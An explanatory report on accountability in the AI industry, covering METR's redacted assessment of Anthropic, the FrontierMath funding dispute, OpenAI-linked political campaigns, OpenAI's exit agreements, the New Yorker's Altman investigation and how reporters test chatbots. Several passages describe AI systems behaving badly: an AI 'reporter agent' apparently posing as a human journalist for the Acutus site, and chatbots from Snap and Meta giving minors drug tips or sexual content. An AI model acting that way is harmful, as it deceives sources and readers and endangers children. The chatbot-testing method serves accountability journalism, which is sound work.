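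Observers differed over whether the report was worth the redactions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would have liked fewer, but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he wanted Congress to see the full text. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had set a higher standard in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that scientists can form their own views, and that this also makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". METR's November assessment falls well short of that standard, although Anthropic, not METR, made the redactions.

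Anthropic dropped a planned check from the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

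On the same day, METR published its criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa.

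The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' November assessment, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

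Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since its best estimate was below two, but it left out the company's own doubt. METR discovered this because Anthropic shared the private version with it and allowed the comparison to be published. A reporter would have needed a leak. This is the best case for contracted evaluation, but it depends on the company's willingness to be embarrassed, and Anthropic could have redacted the comparison too.

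### Funding that came out late

Everyone who read METR's work on Anthropic knew about METR's arrangement with the company. But when OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, the mathematicians who had helped create one of the tests didn't know OpenAI had paid for it.

The test was FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The problems were "new and unpublished", so their answers could not have been in a model's training data. Earlier models from OpenAI and Google had solved less than 2% of them, and o3 solved just over 25%. OpenAI had apparently told Epoch not to reveal that OpenAI had funded the work until the day it announced o3, as Meyer reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025), in Fortune. A contractor for Epoch then complained in an online post that the contributing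 mathematicians had not known about the funding. In January 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented the group from disclosing it earlier.

OpenAI's access to the problems was a larger concern than its funding, because funding alone is unlikely to distort a test in which answers are either right or wrong. Besiroglu confirmed that the company had a large share of the problems and their solutions. If OpenAI had trained o3 on them, the score would have measured memory as well as mathematical ability. Even without training on them, engineers could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model.

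Epoch had two safeguards. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the material, and Epoch had kept back a hold-out set of problems that OpenAI had never seen. If a model did much worse on the hold-out set than on equally hard problems that OpenAI possessed, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the company had trained on the ones it possessed.

Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement. The company had not answered Fortune's question about it when Meyer's article appeared. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry's claims, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and accused OpenAI of making itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. Those charges go further than the evidence about the funding. But because of the secrecy, viewers didn't know they had a reason to ask about the hold-out set, and the mathematicians couldn't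 decide whether they wanted to help OpenAI.

In spring 2026 critics said that OpenAI had quietly "astroturfed" a children's safety coalition to lend credibility to its policy agenda. Astroturfing means organising or paying for a campaign that passes as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) mentions the accusation in one sentence and gives no sums, names or documents, so there is too little detail to judge whether it is true. An OpenAI spokesman told the New York Times in May that the company had proposed some of the country's strongest rules on children's safety. Even if that is true, parents and legislators would want to know who had paid for a coalition that supported those rules.

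### Paid influencers

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates. The $125 million group started in August 2025 to oppose AI regulation by individual states and support candidates friendly to the industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. Its main backers are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, is an advocacy nonprofit.

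In spring 2026 someone offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to spread Build American AI's message about the dangers of Chinese AI. Lorenz, who covers influencers and politics, wrote about the campaign for WIRED in May. Marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video. An employee of SM4, the agency that ran the campaign, said the goal was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's AI progress as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes the article at length.

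A viewer who hears from five influencers that Chinese AI threatens Americans will probably assume that each reached that view separately. People can hold the view sincerely and for good reasons, but if Build American AI paid all five, the viewer has learned only what Build American AI thinks. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* describes Build American AI's payments to influencers as undisclosed. An influencer can solve much of this problem by naming the sponsor in the video.

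OpenAI's connection to the campaign is in dispute. A company spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June OpenAI wrote that Brockman and his wife, Anna, supported the super PAC in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct the super PAC's activities or have "visibility into their operations".

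Obsolete doubts this, and gives several reasons:

- Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million. He had told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission.
- Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive whose department now includes the talk show TBPN, helped to set up the super PAC. He says he isn't involved in its daily operations or decisions.
- Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter in June. OpenAI again denied it.

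Leamer's message is the only item on the list that points to company money, and he may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. The other two items are evidence of influence. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, argued that Lehane could shut the group down if he wanted to, and invited corrections. Obsolete reports that nobody offered one, but a lack of replies on social media is weak evidence that he was right. Leading the Future can fairly be called a super PAC that OpenAI's president funds. Some critics call it "OpenAI's super PAC", but that phrase assumes the group is the company's, which OpenAI denies.

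### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, asking for comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The story was to appear in a publication called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the story's full title and framed the issue in loaded terms. Calvin could answer only in writing, to a general address for reporters. He sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, who searched for a Michael Chen at Acutus and found nobody.

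Acutus had launched on 29 December 2025 and had since published 94 full-length articles. It described its work as "independent reporting" but named no reporters, editors or owners. Johnston ran the email and every article through Pangram, software that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Pangram classed the email and 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, another 28% of the articles as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three as written by people.

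Detectors like Pangram make mistakes. They work from patterns in wording, so they may wrongly flag the work of someone who writes formulaically or has asked a chatbot to tidy up a draft. Johnston relied on the company's claim of a near-zero false alarm rate, which he considered credible. Even if the true rate were 5%, Pangram would wrongly flag only about five of 94 human-written articles, far fewer than the 91 it flagged. But this assumes that the errors are independent, and one writer with an unlucky style could cause many of them. The result for a single email is weaker evidence than the result for the whole site. Detectors also can't show whether an editor checked the facts or who paid for the work.

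The site's own code was better evidence. The code Acutus sent to each visitor's browser included parts of its private editing system. Johnston found a form with a field for background information "for the AI to use when generating questions and writing the story", and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Other fields referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent".

A public web address on the site also returned internal records for every article. After an AI reviewer listed possible problems, someone or something typically resolved them all within 44 seconds of the first one and published the article 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but Acutus published them anyway. Some records kept an earlier wording under the name "aiOriginalText".

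Together with the Pangram results, these records leave little doubt that Acutus used AI to draft and review its articles. Johnston also inferred that Michael Chen was a program, but qualified this with "appears" and "almost certainly". The inference is consistent with the written-only interview and the fields for an AI interviewer, but a person could have sent the email under a false name. At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, had answered such a request. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he called the work of "independent journalists".

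Johnston did not find the name of an owner or a funder in the code. He suggested a chain of business relationships instead:

1. Patrick Hynes runs a public relations firm called Novus Public Affairs. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or shared two of them. Acutus quoted him in an article without mentioning any connection, and its coverage often suited Novus's clients.
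2. Novus listed Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client on its website.
3. Zac Moffatt, the chief executive of Targeted Victory, co-founded Leading the Future.
4. Leading the Future gets much of its money from Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz.

The last three links are documented. The evidence for the first, on which the others depend, is circumstantial, although the overlap with Novus's clients is striking. In January, for example, Acutus attacked the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, was a Novus client and had lobbied for the reform. Acutus's internal record for the article listed "PhRMA statements" as a source, though the published text quoted nobody from PhRMA.

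Hynes's firm could have run Acutus without Leading the Future paying for it. A public relations firm has many clients, and by Johnston's count only about 15% of the site's articles were about AI. He found that more than twice as many read like advocacy for particular interests, such as drug companies, cryptocurrency firms and Republican candidates for the Senate. He showed no invoice, contract or insider testimony. His headline said that the super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, and his text said that it "may be" using it.

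Johnston's article includes no reply from Hynes, Novus, Leading the Future or OpenAI. After publication, Leading the Future said it had not known about Acutus and did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended its dealings with the vendor. The statement confirms that someone working for the super PAC had used the site, which Johnston had been unable to prove. It doesn't settle whether the super PAC's money paid for any of the articles. Plagiarism Today reports that OpenAI also distanced itself.

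Johnston has a stake in the subject. He heads The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit that campaigns on OpenAI's conduct and owns Model Republic, which published his investigation. He also wrote that the political network around Leading the Future had attacked him through an anonymous account on X. Calvin, who gave him the email, works for a group that supports AI regulation. A reader commented under the article that Model Republic should explain who runs it and who funds it, which was a reasonable request because the outlet was exposing someone else's anonymity. Johnston's stake matters little for his findings about the code, because anyone with a browser could have looked at the same files. It matters more for his findings about the funding, because he chose which connections to follow and how much weight to give them.

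Others retold the story with less caution than he had. Plagiarism Today wrote that "massive companies, Super PACs and PR firms" had backed the site, but acknowledged later in the same article that the denials might be true.

Acutus seems to have had very few readers, and it published nothing new between Johnston's investigation and Plagiarism Today's article. But it could still cause trouble by posing as a news outlet. One of its targets was John Sherman, a former broadcaster who campaigns on AI risk and runs a video production firm. Acutus reported that it had asked each of the firm's listed clients whether they knew about remarks he had made on a podcast and whether they planned to keep working with him.

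## How reporters get and check information from insiders

Acutus's email to Nathan Calvin looked like a real reporter's first approach, but Tyler Johnston could find no such reporter. People who work at AI companies have reason to check that a journalist is real before they answer. They risk more than Calvin did, because an employer who finds out may fire or sue them. Most newsrooms follow much the same steps in investigations that depend on insiders, and an investigation can fail at any step.

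### From first contact to publication

Reporters often start with people who have just left a company, because they know how it works and it can no longer fire them. A reporter finds them through resignation posts, court filings and professional networking sites, and asks each one whom else to call. The people who answer aren't a fair sample. Someone who left angry has more reason to talk than someone who is content and owns valuable shares, and sources tend to suggest their friends. Calling people nobody suggested, including the subject's allies, reduces the bias. A reporter can also expose a source by writing to a work email account that the employer can search.

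Before the interview starts, the two agree on what the reporter may do with the answers. The usual terms are:

- On the record: the reporter may quote the source by name.
- On background: the reporter may publish the information, but may describe the source only in words they have agreed on, such as "a former employee".
- Off the record: the reporter may not publish what the source tells her, though she may look for the same information elsewhere.

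Newsrooms define terms such as "on background" differently, so a source who thinks it rules out direct quotation may be quoted anyway. The agreed description of the source can also be too vague to help readers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) attributes its account of a staff meeting to "a person familiar with the matter", so readers can't tell whether that person attended the meeting or has a grievance. A description such as "a researcher who was in the room" would help readers more, but it would also make the source easier for the company to identify.

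Documents are usually better evidence than memories, and insiders know they can be dangerous. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a memo criticising Sam Altman to the company's independent directors. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, shows that he sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. Companies can trace leaks by logging who opens a file or by giving each recipient a slightly different version. Reporters prefer complete files to extracts because a source can leave out a message that would change how the others look.

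The reporter then has to establish that a document is genuine. She can compare its layout, dates and signatures with papers she knows to be real, ask a second recipient for a copy, and put passages to the company to see whether it disputes them. A single match isn't enough, because someone may have altered one page in a set of real ones. A genuine document can also be wrong, since an executive's angry memo proves what he wrote but not that events happened as he described them.

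To confirm an insider's claim, a reporter needs independent corroboration, which is a second person or record whose information doesn't come from the first. Suppose an engineer tells three colleagues that the chief executive lied in a meeting, and all three tell a reporter. They are all repeating one person's account. Asking each of them how they know usually reveals this, unless they have forgotten where they heard it.

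Some magazines next hand the draft to fact-checkers, who call the sources again and go through it statement by statement. Ronan Farrow wrote that the first closing meeting for the *New Yorker* article on Altman that he reported with Andrew Marantz lasted nearly eight hours, with deliberation about each sentence. Checkers catch wrong dates and misquotations, but they can do little when two people remember a private conversation differently, except make sure that both versions appear. Readers can still be puzzled by the result. One asked online whether the reporters had put Altman's failure to recall an episode in parentheses because they gave it less weight.

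Lawyers read the draft mainly for defamation and breach of confidence. They ask what evidence supports each damaging statement, and whether the newsroom could use that evidence in court without naming a source. A lawyer may cut a true statement if the newsroom can't afford to defend a lawsuit over it, even one it would win.

The last step is the right of reply, which gives the company a chance to respond before publication. If the reporter sends her findings too early, the company can warn its staff or publish its own version first, but an hour's notice is too short for a proper answer. A company can also reply without answering the question. When the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked OpenAI in May 2024 whether its promise not to take back departing employees' equity was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

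### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper had asked about papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees. In May, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on the long-term risks of AI, had both resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Outsiders speculated about the reasons while former employees kept quiet. On 17 May Piper reported that she had seen the agreement that explained much of this silence. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted its main terms from her story. It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the company shares or similar units they had already earned, which for many people were worth millions of dollars.

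The agreement was hard to report on because its secrecy clause barred anyone who had signed from describing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left without signing, could discuss it publicly.

The pressure on leavers built up in stages:

1. Many employees received more of their pay in units that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's profits than in salary.
2. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving, or lose the units. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue, so few people gave this line much thought.
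3. When they left, OpenAI sent them a release that also contained the lifelong ban on criticism and the ban on mentioning it.
4. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. The employees had sixty days under their original papers, but only a week to accept the agreement in front of them.
5. One man declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that it could prevent him from selling them. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff depended on sales that the company organised.

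OpenAI resisted when at least two people asked for more time, and told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity", according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid even truthful criticism of a company, are common when an employer offers a departing employee extra money, but OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

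Altman replied on X on 18 May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the statement. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity and said OpenAI had never used it. He apologised, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

His reply confirmed Piper's central finding but raised a new question about what the executives had known. Four days later she published a second story, based on a much larger set of leaked documents with signatures on them:

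- On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. Piper wrote that they gave the company "near-arbitrary authority" to take back former employees' equity or to stop them from selling it.
- Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice-president of people, had signed a separation letter with the sixty-day deadline, a passage that the blogger Hasnain quotes.
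- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement itself. Vox found such wording in papers with his signature from as late as 29 April 2024.

Kwon had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for the delay.

Piper wrote that the signatures complicated the executives' apologies. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* went further, saying the documents suggested Altman did know. He may have, but his signature doesn't prove it. Chief executives sign long documents prepared by lawyers, and Altman may not have read every clause. Even if he had, he may not have known that staff were using the clause to threaten people, which is one way to read "this was happening". Still, the power to take back earned equity is unusual enough that someone senior should have noticed it, and three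 other executives had signed papers that applied it. The documents make it hard to believe that nobody at the top of OpenAI knew, but they don't establish whether Altman did.

Testimony hasn't settled the question either. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. One of them declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. This former researcher had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

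OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of the first story. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions at a staff meeting on 22 May, and the next day the company wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and release people already bound by one "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

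Some former employees therefore remained under their agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of former employees. Critics pointed out that the message made no promise about access to future share sales, which OpenAI had also threatened to deny. Nobody has disproved OpenAI's claim that it never took back anyone's vested equity, but Piper's reporting doesn't depend on that, because the threat could work without being carried out.

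### The New Yorker's investigation of Altman

Piper could prove her main point with a contract, but Farrow and Marantz were trying to establish whether people could trust Altman, which no single document could settle. They worked on the story for about eighteen months and interviewed more than 100 people. They also drew on hundreds of pages of internal records, according to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*. The *New Yorker* published the story in April 2026 as *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* It ran to 16,000 words, according to Lawfare's introduction to the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

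They began with the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid", and then took him back. Roughly 95% of employees had signed a letter demanding his return. The board gave almost no examples of what he had done. Farrow told Katie Couric that some of its members now say they followed bad legal advice when they kept quiet. For years afterwards, people in Silicon Valley wondered whether Sutskever had discovered something terrible.

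Farrow and Marantz obtained memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who was a senior figure at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of these documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever began his 52-page memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another.

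The reporters described several of the episodes in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with David Remnick, the magazine's editor. The most alarming was an early discussion at OpenAI about setting the United States, China and Russia against each other by selling future AI to the highest bidder. Some employees threatened to resign over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and it never happened. Marantz said one defence was that OpenAI had discussed giving the technology to governments, not selling it.

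In another episode, during a meeting, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of working against him and named another executive as his source. The executive came in and denied having said it. Altman then denied having named the executive, according to someone who was there.

In February 2026, Altman said publicly that OpenAI stood with Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Marantz, Altman was privately negotiating for the same contract. This account is easier to check than the one of the meeting with the Amodeis, because public statements and contract negotiations leave dated records. In a more trivial case, colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke.

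Remnick said the reporters had interviewed Altman six times, and Farrow answered that it was more than a dozen by the end of fact-checking. Altman told them that his dislike of conflict and longstanding need to please people had caused problems, but that he had changed. He also said he had adapted his views on AI to new circumstances, which Marantz found unconvincing. In OpenAI's early years Altman had recruited researchers by warning that AI might kill everyone, and Marantz thought he had since changed the subject without explaining why he was less afraid. Farrow was more sympathetic and said he did not come away thinking of Altman as a villain.

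The following month Altman testified in Musk's case against OpenAI. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he rejected former colleagues' testimony that he was dishonest (*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

### Why many small episodes are hard to prove

Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, told the same court that there was "no one single cause" and that the board had acted on a pattern of problems with his honesty and resistance to its oversight. Marantz argued that this also explains the long silence, because simple damning evidence would have come out years earlier.

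A reporter with one decisive document mainly has to show that it is genuine and means what it appears to mean. To show a pattern, the reporter has to verify many episodes, and each could have an innocent explanation. Altman may have been joking, may have changed his mind, or may have misheard. Suppose an article describes twenty episodes and each has an 80% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about sixteen will be right, which may be enough to show a pattern, but the chance that all twenty are right is only about 1%. The subject can almost certainly find a mistake and use it to discredit the rest.

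But the errors may not be independent, in which case the pattern itself can be wrong. Sutskever's testimony shows how. "Most or all" of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. For a claim about why Altman had left his previous job at Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, Sutskever relied on Murati's account of what Lightcap had told her. He never asked Lightcap, and he didn't speak to several other people whose experiences the memo described. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He still believed what Murati had told him, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now thought secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

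Toner testified that a starting point for the board's decision was when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. A reporter who interviewed Toner, Sutskever and Murati might therefore hear the same story from all three, even though part of it came only from Murati.

Other parts did not. Sutskever testified from first-hand knowledge that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Amodei had left OpenAI well before Sutskever wrote his memo, so Amodei's notes on his own dealings with Altman probably rest on separate experiences. If Murati was wrong about everything, the case against Altman would be much weaker but would not disappear.

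There is also no obvious standard of comparison. Reporters who spent eighteen months asking over 100 people about any other chief executive would surely find broken promises and contradictory statements. Farrow answers that he had never met anything like it on a story, and that people could hardly talk about anything else after leaving a room with Altman. His impression deserves some weight because he has investigated many powerful people, but it is still an impression, and people in a small industry repeat one another's opinions.

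Lying is also hard to prove, because the word implies that Altman knew what he said was false. A former board member told the reporters that Altman "believes the shifting realities of his sales pitches" as he makes them. Reporters can learn only so much about what someone was thinking from evidence of what he did. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sutskever had waited until the make-up of the board would allow it to replace Altman, and that he had expected staff to cheer. Sutskever, who had not spoken to the reporter, confirmed under oath that he had waited but denied that he had expected cheering. He said he had thought employees would not feel strongly either way.

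### Sources with a stake

Many of the people who accuse Altman of dishonesty compete with him, have sued him or have lost a fight with him. OpenAI makes this objection about Musk, saying his lawsuit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to his own AI company. The same objection applies to some degree to nearly everyone who saw the events.

| Source | What they could know at first hand | Interests |
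|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Altman's dealings with him as co-founder and director | Founded another AI company; still has a financial interest in OpenAI |
| Murati | Daily work with Altman as a senior executive | Says Altman undermined her; later founded an AI company |
| Amodei | OpenAI's management before he left | Runs Anthropic |
| Toner | The board's dealings with Altman | Lost her seat when Altman returned |
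| Musk | OpenAI's founding and early years | Owns a competitor; sued OpenAI and Altman |
| Altman | Almost every disputed episode | His job, his reputation and OpenAI's value |

Reporters can't exclude every source who has an interest in the story, because everyone they could interview has one, including Altman. A source's interests can also conflict. Sutskever testified that the value of his stake in OpenAI had risen since he left, and that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Testimony that damaged OpenAI could therefore cost him money, although it could also help his new company. He and Murati also criticised Musk, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had simply taken his side. Sutskever said Musk's push for control of OpenAI "just felt aggressive", and Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos".

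But accusers' interests can also align without anyone having planned it. Sutskever recalled that shortly after the firing, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive director. He also recalled an article she had published the month before that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Her account of Altman may still be true, and she may have admired Anthropic because she had come to distrust him. But a reader who knows about the merger proposal and the article can ask for more evidence than her word.

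Documents solve much of the problem of sources' motives. Once Altman had acknowledged the provision in the exit agreement, it no longer mattered why someone had given the agreement to Piper, because the wording was the same whoever leaked it. Checking can also expose false claims from people with a stake in the story. Farrow said that close to a dozen officials, investors and rivals had called him to push allegations about Altman's private life. Intermediaries of Musk, some of them on his payroll, had compiled dossiers. Many people in the industry treated one serious sexual allegation as common knowledge. After months of checking, Farrow and Marantz found no evidence for it, and they reported this along with the rivals' campaign. Musk declined an interview, but intermediaries of his responded during fact-checking.

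This speaks well of the reporters, but it also weakens their argument from the number of people who call Altman a liar. Many people confidently repeated an allegation for which the reporters found no evidence, so the number alone proves little. Episodes that someone saw or recorded are better evidence.

Claims are harder to corroborate when the alleged events would leave little evidence. Altman's sister, Annie, has accused him of sexual abuse, which he denies. Farrow, whose own family has been through such allegations, told Couric that "you want to apply all due skepticism to the claim". The article describes the dispute and the limits of what outsiders can verify. More interviews with colleagues at OpenAI could not have resolved the dispute.

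Corroboration also cannot correct for what sources choose to hand over. The leaked messages may all be genuine and still give a misleading picture if nobody leaks the ones in which Altman kept a promise to his own disadvantage. The best remedy is to look for such evidence deliberately. Farrow and Marantz interviewed many of Altman's defenders, though those who work for him also have an interest in how he is portrayed.

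Disclosure also helps readers judge a source. If an article names Amodei and says that he runs Anthropic, they can discount his account as they see fit, though they have to guess by how much. When a source is unnamed, they depend on the reporter to do this. A description such as "a former employee" omits whether the person now works for a competitor, and adding that may be enough to identify her. Whistleblower laws do little to solve this problem because they mostly protect reports to the authorities rather than to the press. Disputes over what unnamed employees believe keep recurring, as they did between Axios and Amodei in November 2026.

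Reporters and publishers have interests to disclose as well. Remnick told listeners that the *New Yorker*'s owner, Condé Nast, has a deal with OpenAI, as many publishers do. If that deal influenced the article, it would probably have made the article kinder to Altman.

In Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever had to answer questions under oath from lawyers on opposing sides, and OpenAI's lawyer went through his memo asking where each claim came from. A reporter can ask the same questions but can't compel a source to answer.

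## How reporters investigate with product tests and public records

Reporters can gather some evidence without an insider's help. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot and record its replies, or read a court exhibit once a judge has made it public. Tyler Johnston didn't need a source inside Acutus because the site sent parts of its editing system to every visitor's browser. Tests and records can also confirm or contradict what a confidential source tells a reporter.

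### Testing a chatbot

Suppose a reporter wants to find out whether a chatbot gives children harmful advice about drugs. She would work roughly as follows:

1. She opens new accounts that differ only in the age of the supposed user, such as 14 and 30. An old account could distort the results, because some chatbots adapt to earlier conversations.
2. She writes her prompts in advance and sticks to them. If she improvises until the chatbot misbehaves, she learns that it can misbehave but not how easily.
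3. She saves every reply, including the harmless ones, with the date and the version of the model.
4. She repeats each prompt, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. She also decides beforehand what counts as harmful.
5. She sends the company her prompts and the replies, so that its engineers can look for an innocent explanation.

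Reporters can answer some questions with only a few trials. 404 Media checked in April 2025 who could open AI Studio, Meta's platform for making and finding chatbots. Adult accounts still could, but minors got an error message. An age limit like this normally works the same way each time, so there was little reason to repeat the test many times.

Testers usually have to lie about who they are, which may break a service's terms of use. The lie does little harm if it goes only to a chatbot, but some tests reach people. When the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed ads for a fake investment scheme on Facebook and Instagram, he told everyone who responded that he was a journalist.

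### Five harmful replies in fifty

A few striking replies show what a chatbot can do but not how often it does it, because readers can't tell how many conversations the reporter had to get them. In November 2026 West Virginia sued Snap over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), the complaint cites tests reported by the Washington Post, in which My AI told a user posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. The tests support the state's allegation that Snap tested the product too little before releasing it to minors, but they don't show how many teenagers received such advice.

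Suppose a reporter runs 50 trials and gets 5 harmful replies. The observed rate is 10%, but another 50 trials would probably give a different number. She can express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If she repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

One standard method, Wilson's, keeps every possible true rate *p* that is close enough to the observed rate:

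|0.10 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 50)

The square root is the standard error, the typical gap between the observed rate and the true one in a sample of this size. Solving for *p* gives an interval of 4.3% to 21.4% for the true rate. To estimate that rate to within about three percentage points, she would need nearly 400 trials.

| Sentence | Can she print it? |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot gave a harmful reply in 5 of our 50 tests." | Yes, that is what happened. |
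| "With prompts like ours, the rate is probably between 4% and 21%." | Yes, if the trials were independent and she describes the prompts. |
| "One in ten of its replies to teenagers is harmful." | No. Her prompts are not a random sample of what teenagers write. |
| "One in ten teenagers gets harmful advice from it." | No. She counted replies, not teenagers. |

Repeated trials of the same prompt may not be independent. If a reporter tried ten prompts five times each and got five harmful replies, all from the same prompt, she has found one bad prompt in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the share of bad prompts runs from about 2% to 40%.

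If a reporter repeats her test after a company announces a fix and gets no harmful replies in 50, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. She can report that she could no longer reproduce the problem, but not that the company has solved it.

### The Wall Street Journal's tests and Meta's figure

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex with users who appeared to be children. Testers had posed as 13- to 17-year-olds in hundreds of conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. A Meta spokesperson called the testing "so manufactured it's hypothetical" and said that over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02% of the chatbots' replies to users under 18.

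Both the Journal and Meta could be right. The Journal tested the safeguards by steering conversations towards sex, whereas Meta's percentage covered everything teenagers asked, presumably including help with homework. A rate of 0.02% is one reply in 5,000, so a random sample of 50 replies would have only a 1% chance of containing a sexual one. But if the chatbots sent minors ten million replies in a month, 2,000 would be sexual. Meta's percentage doesn't show how many teenagers received sexual replies. It also depends on what Meta counted as sexual and which users it knew to be under 18, and outsiders can't check either.

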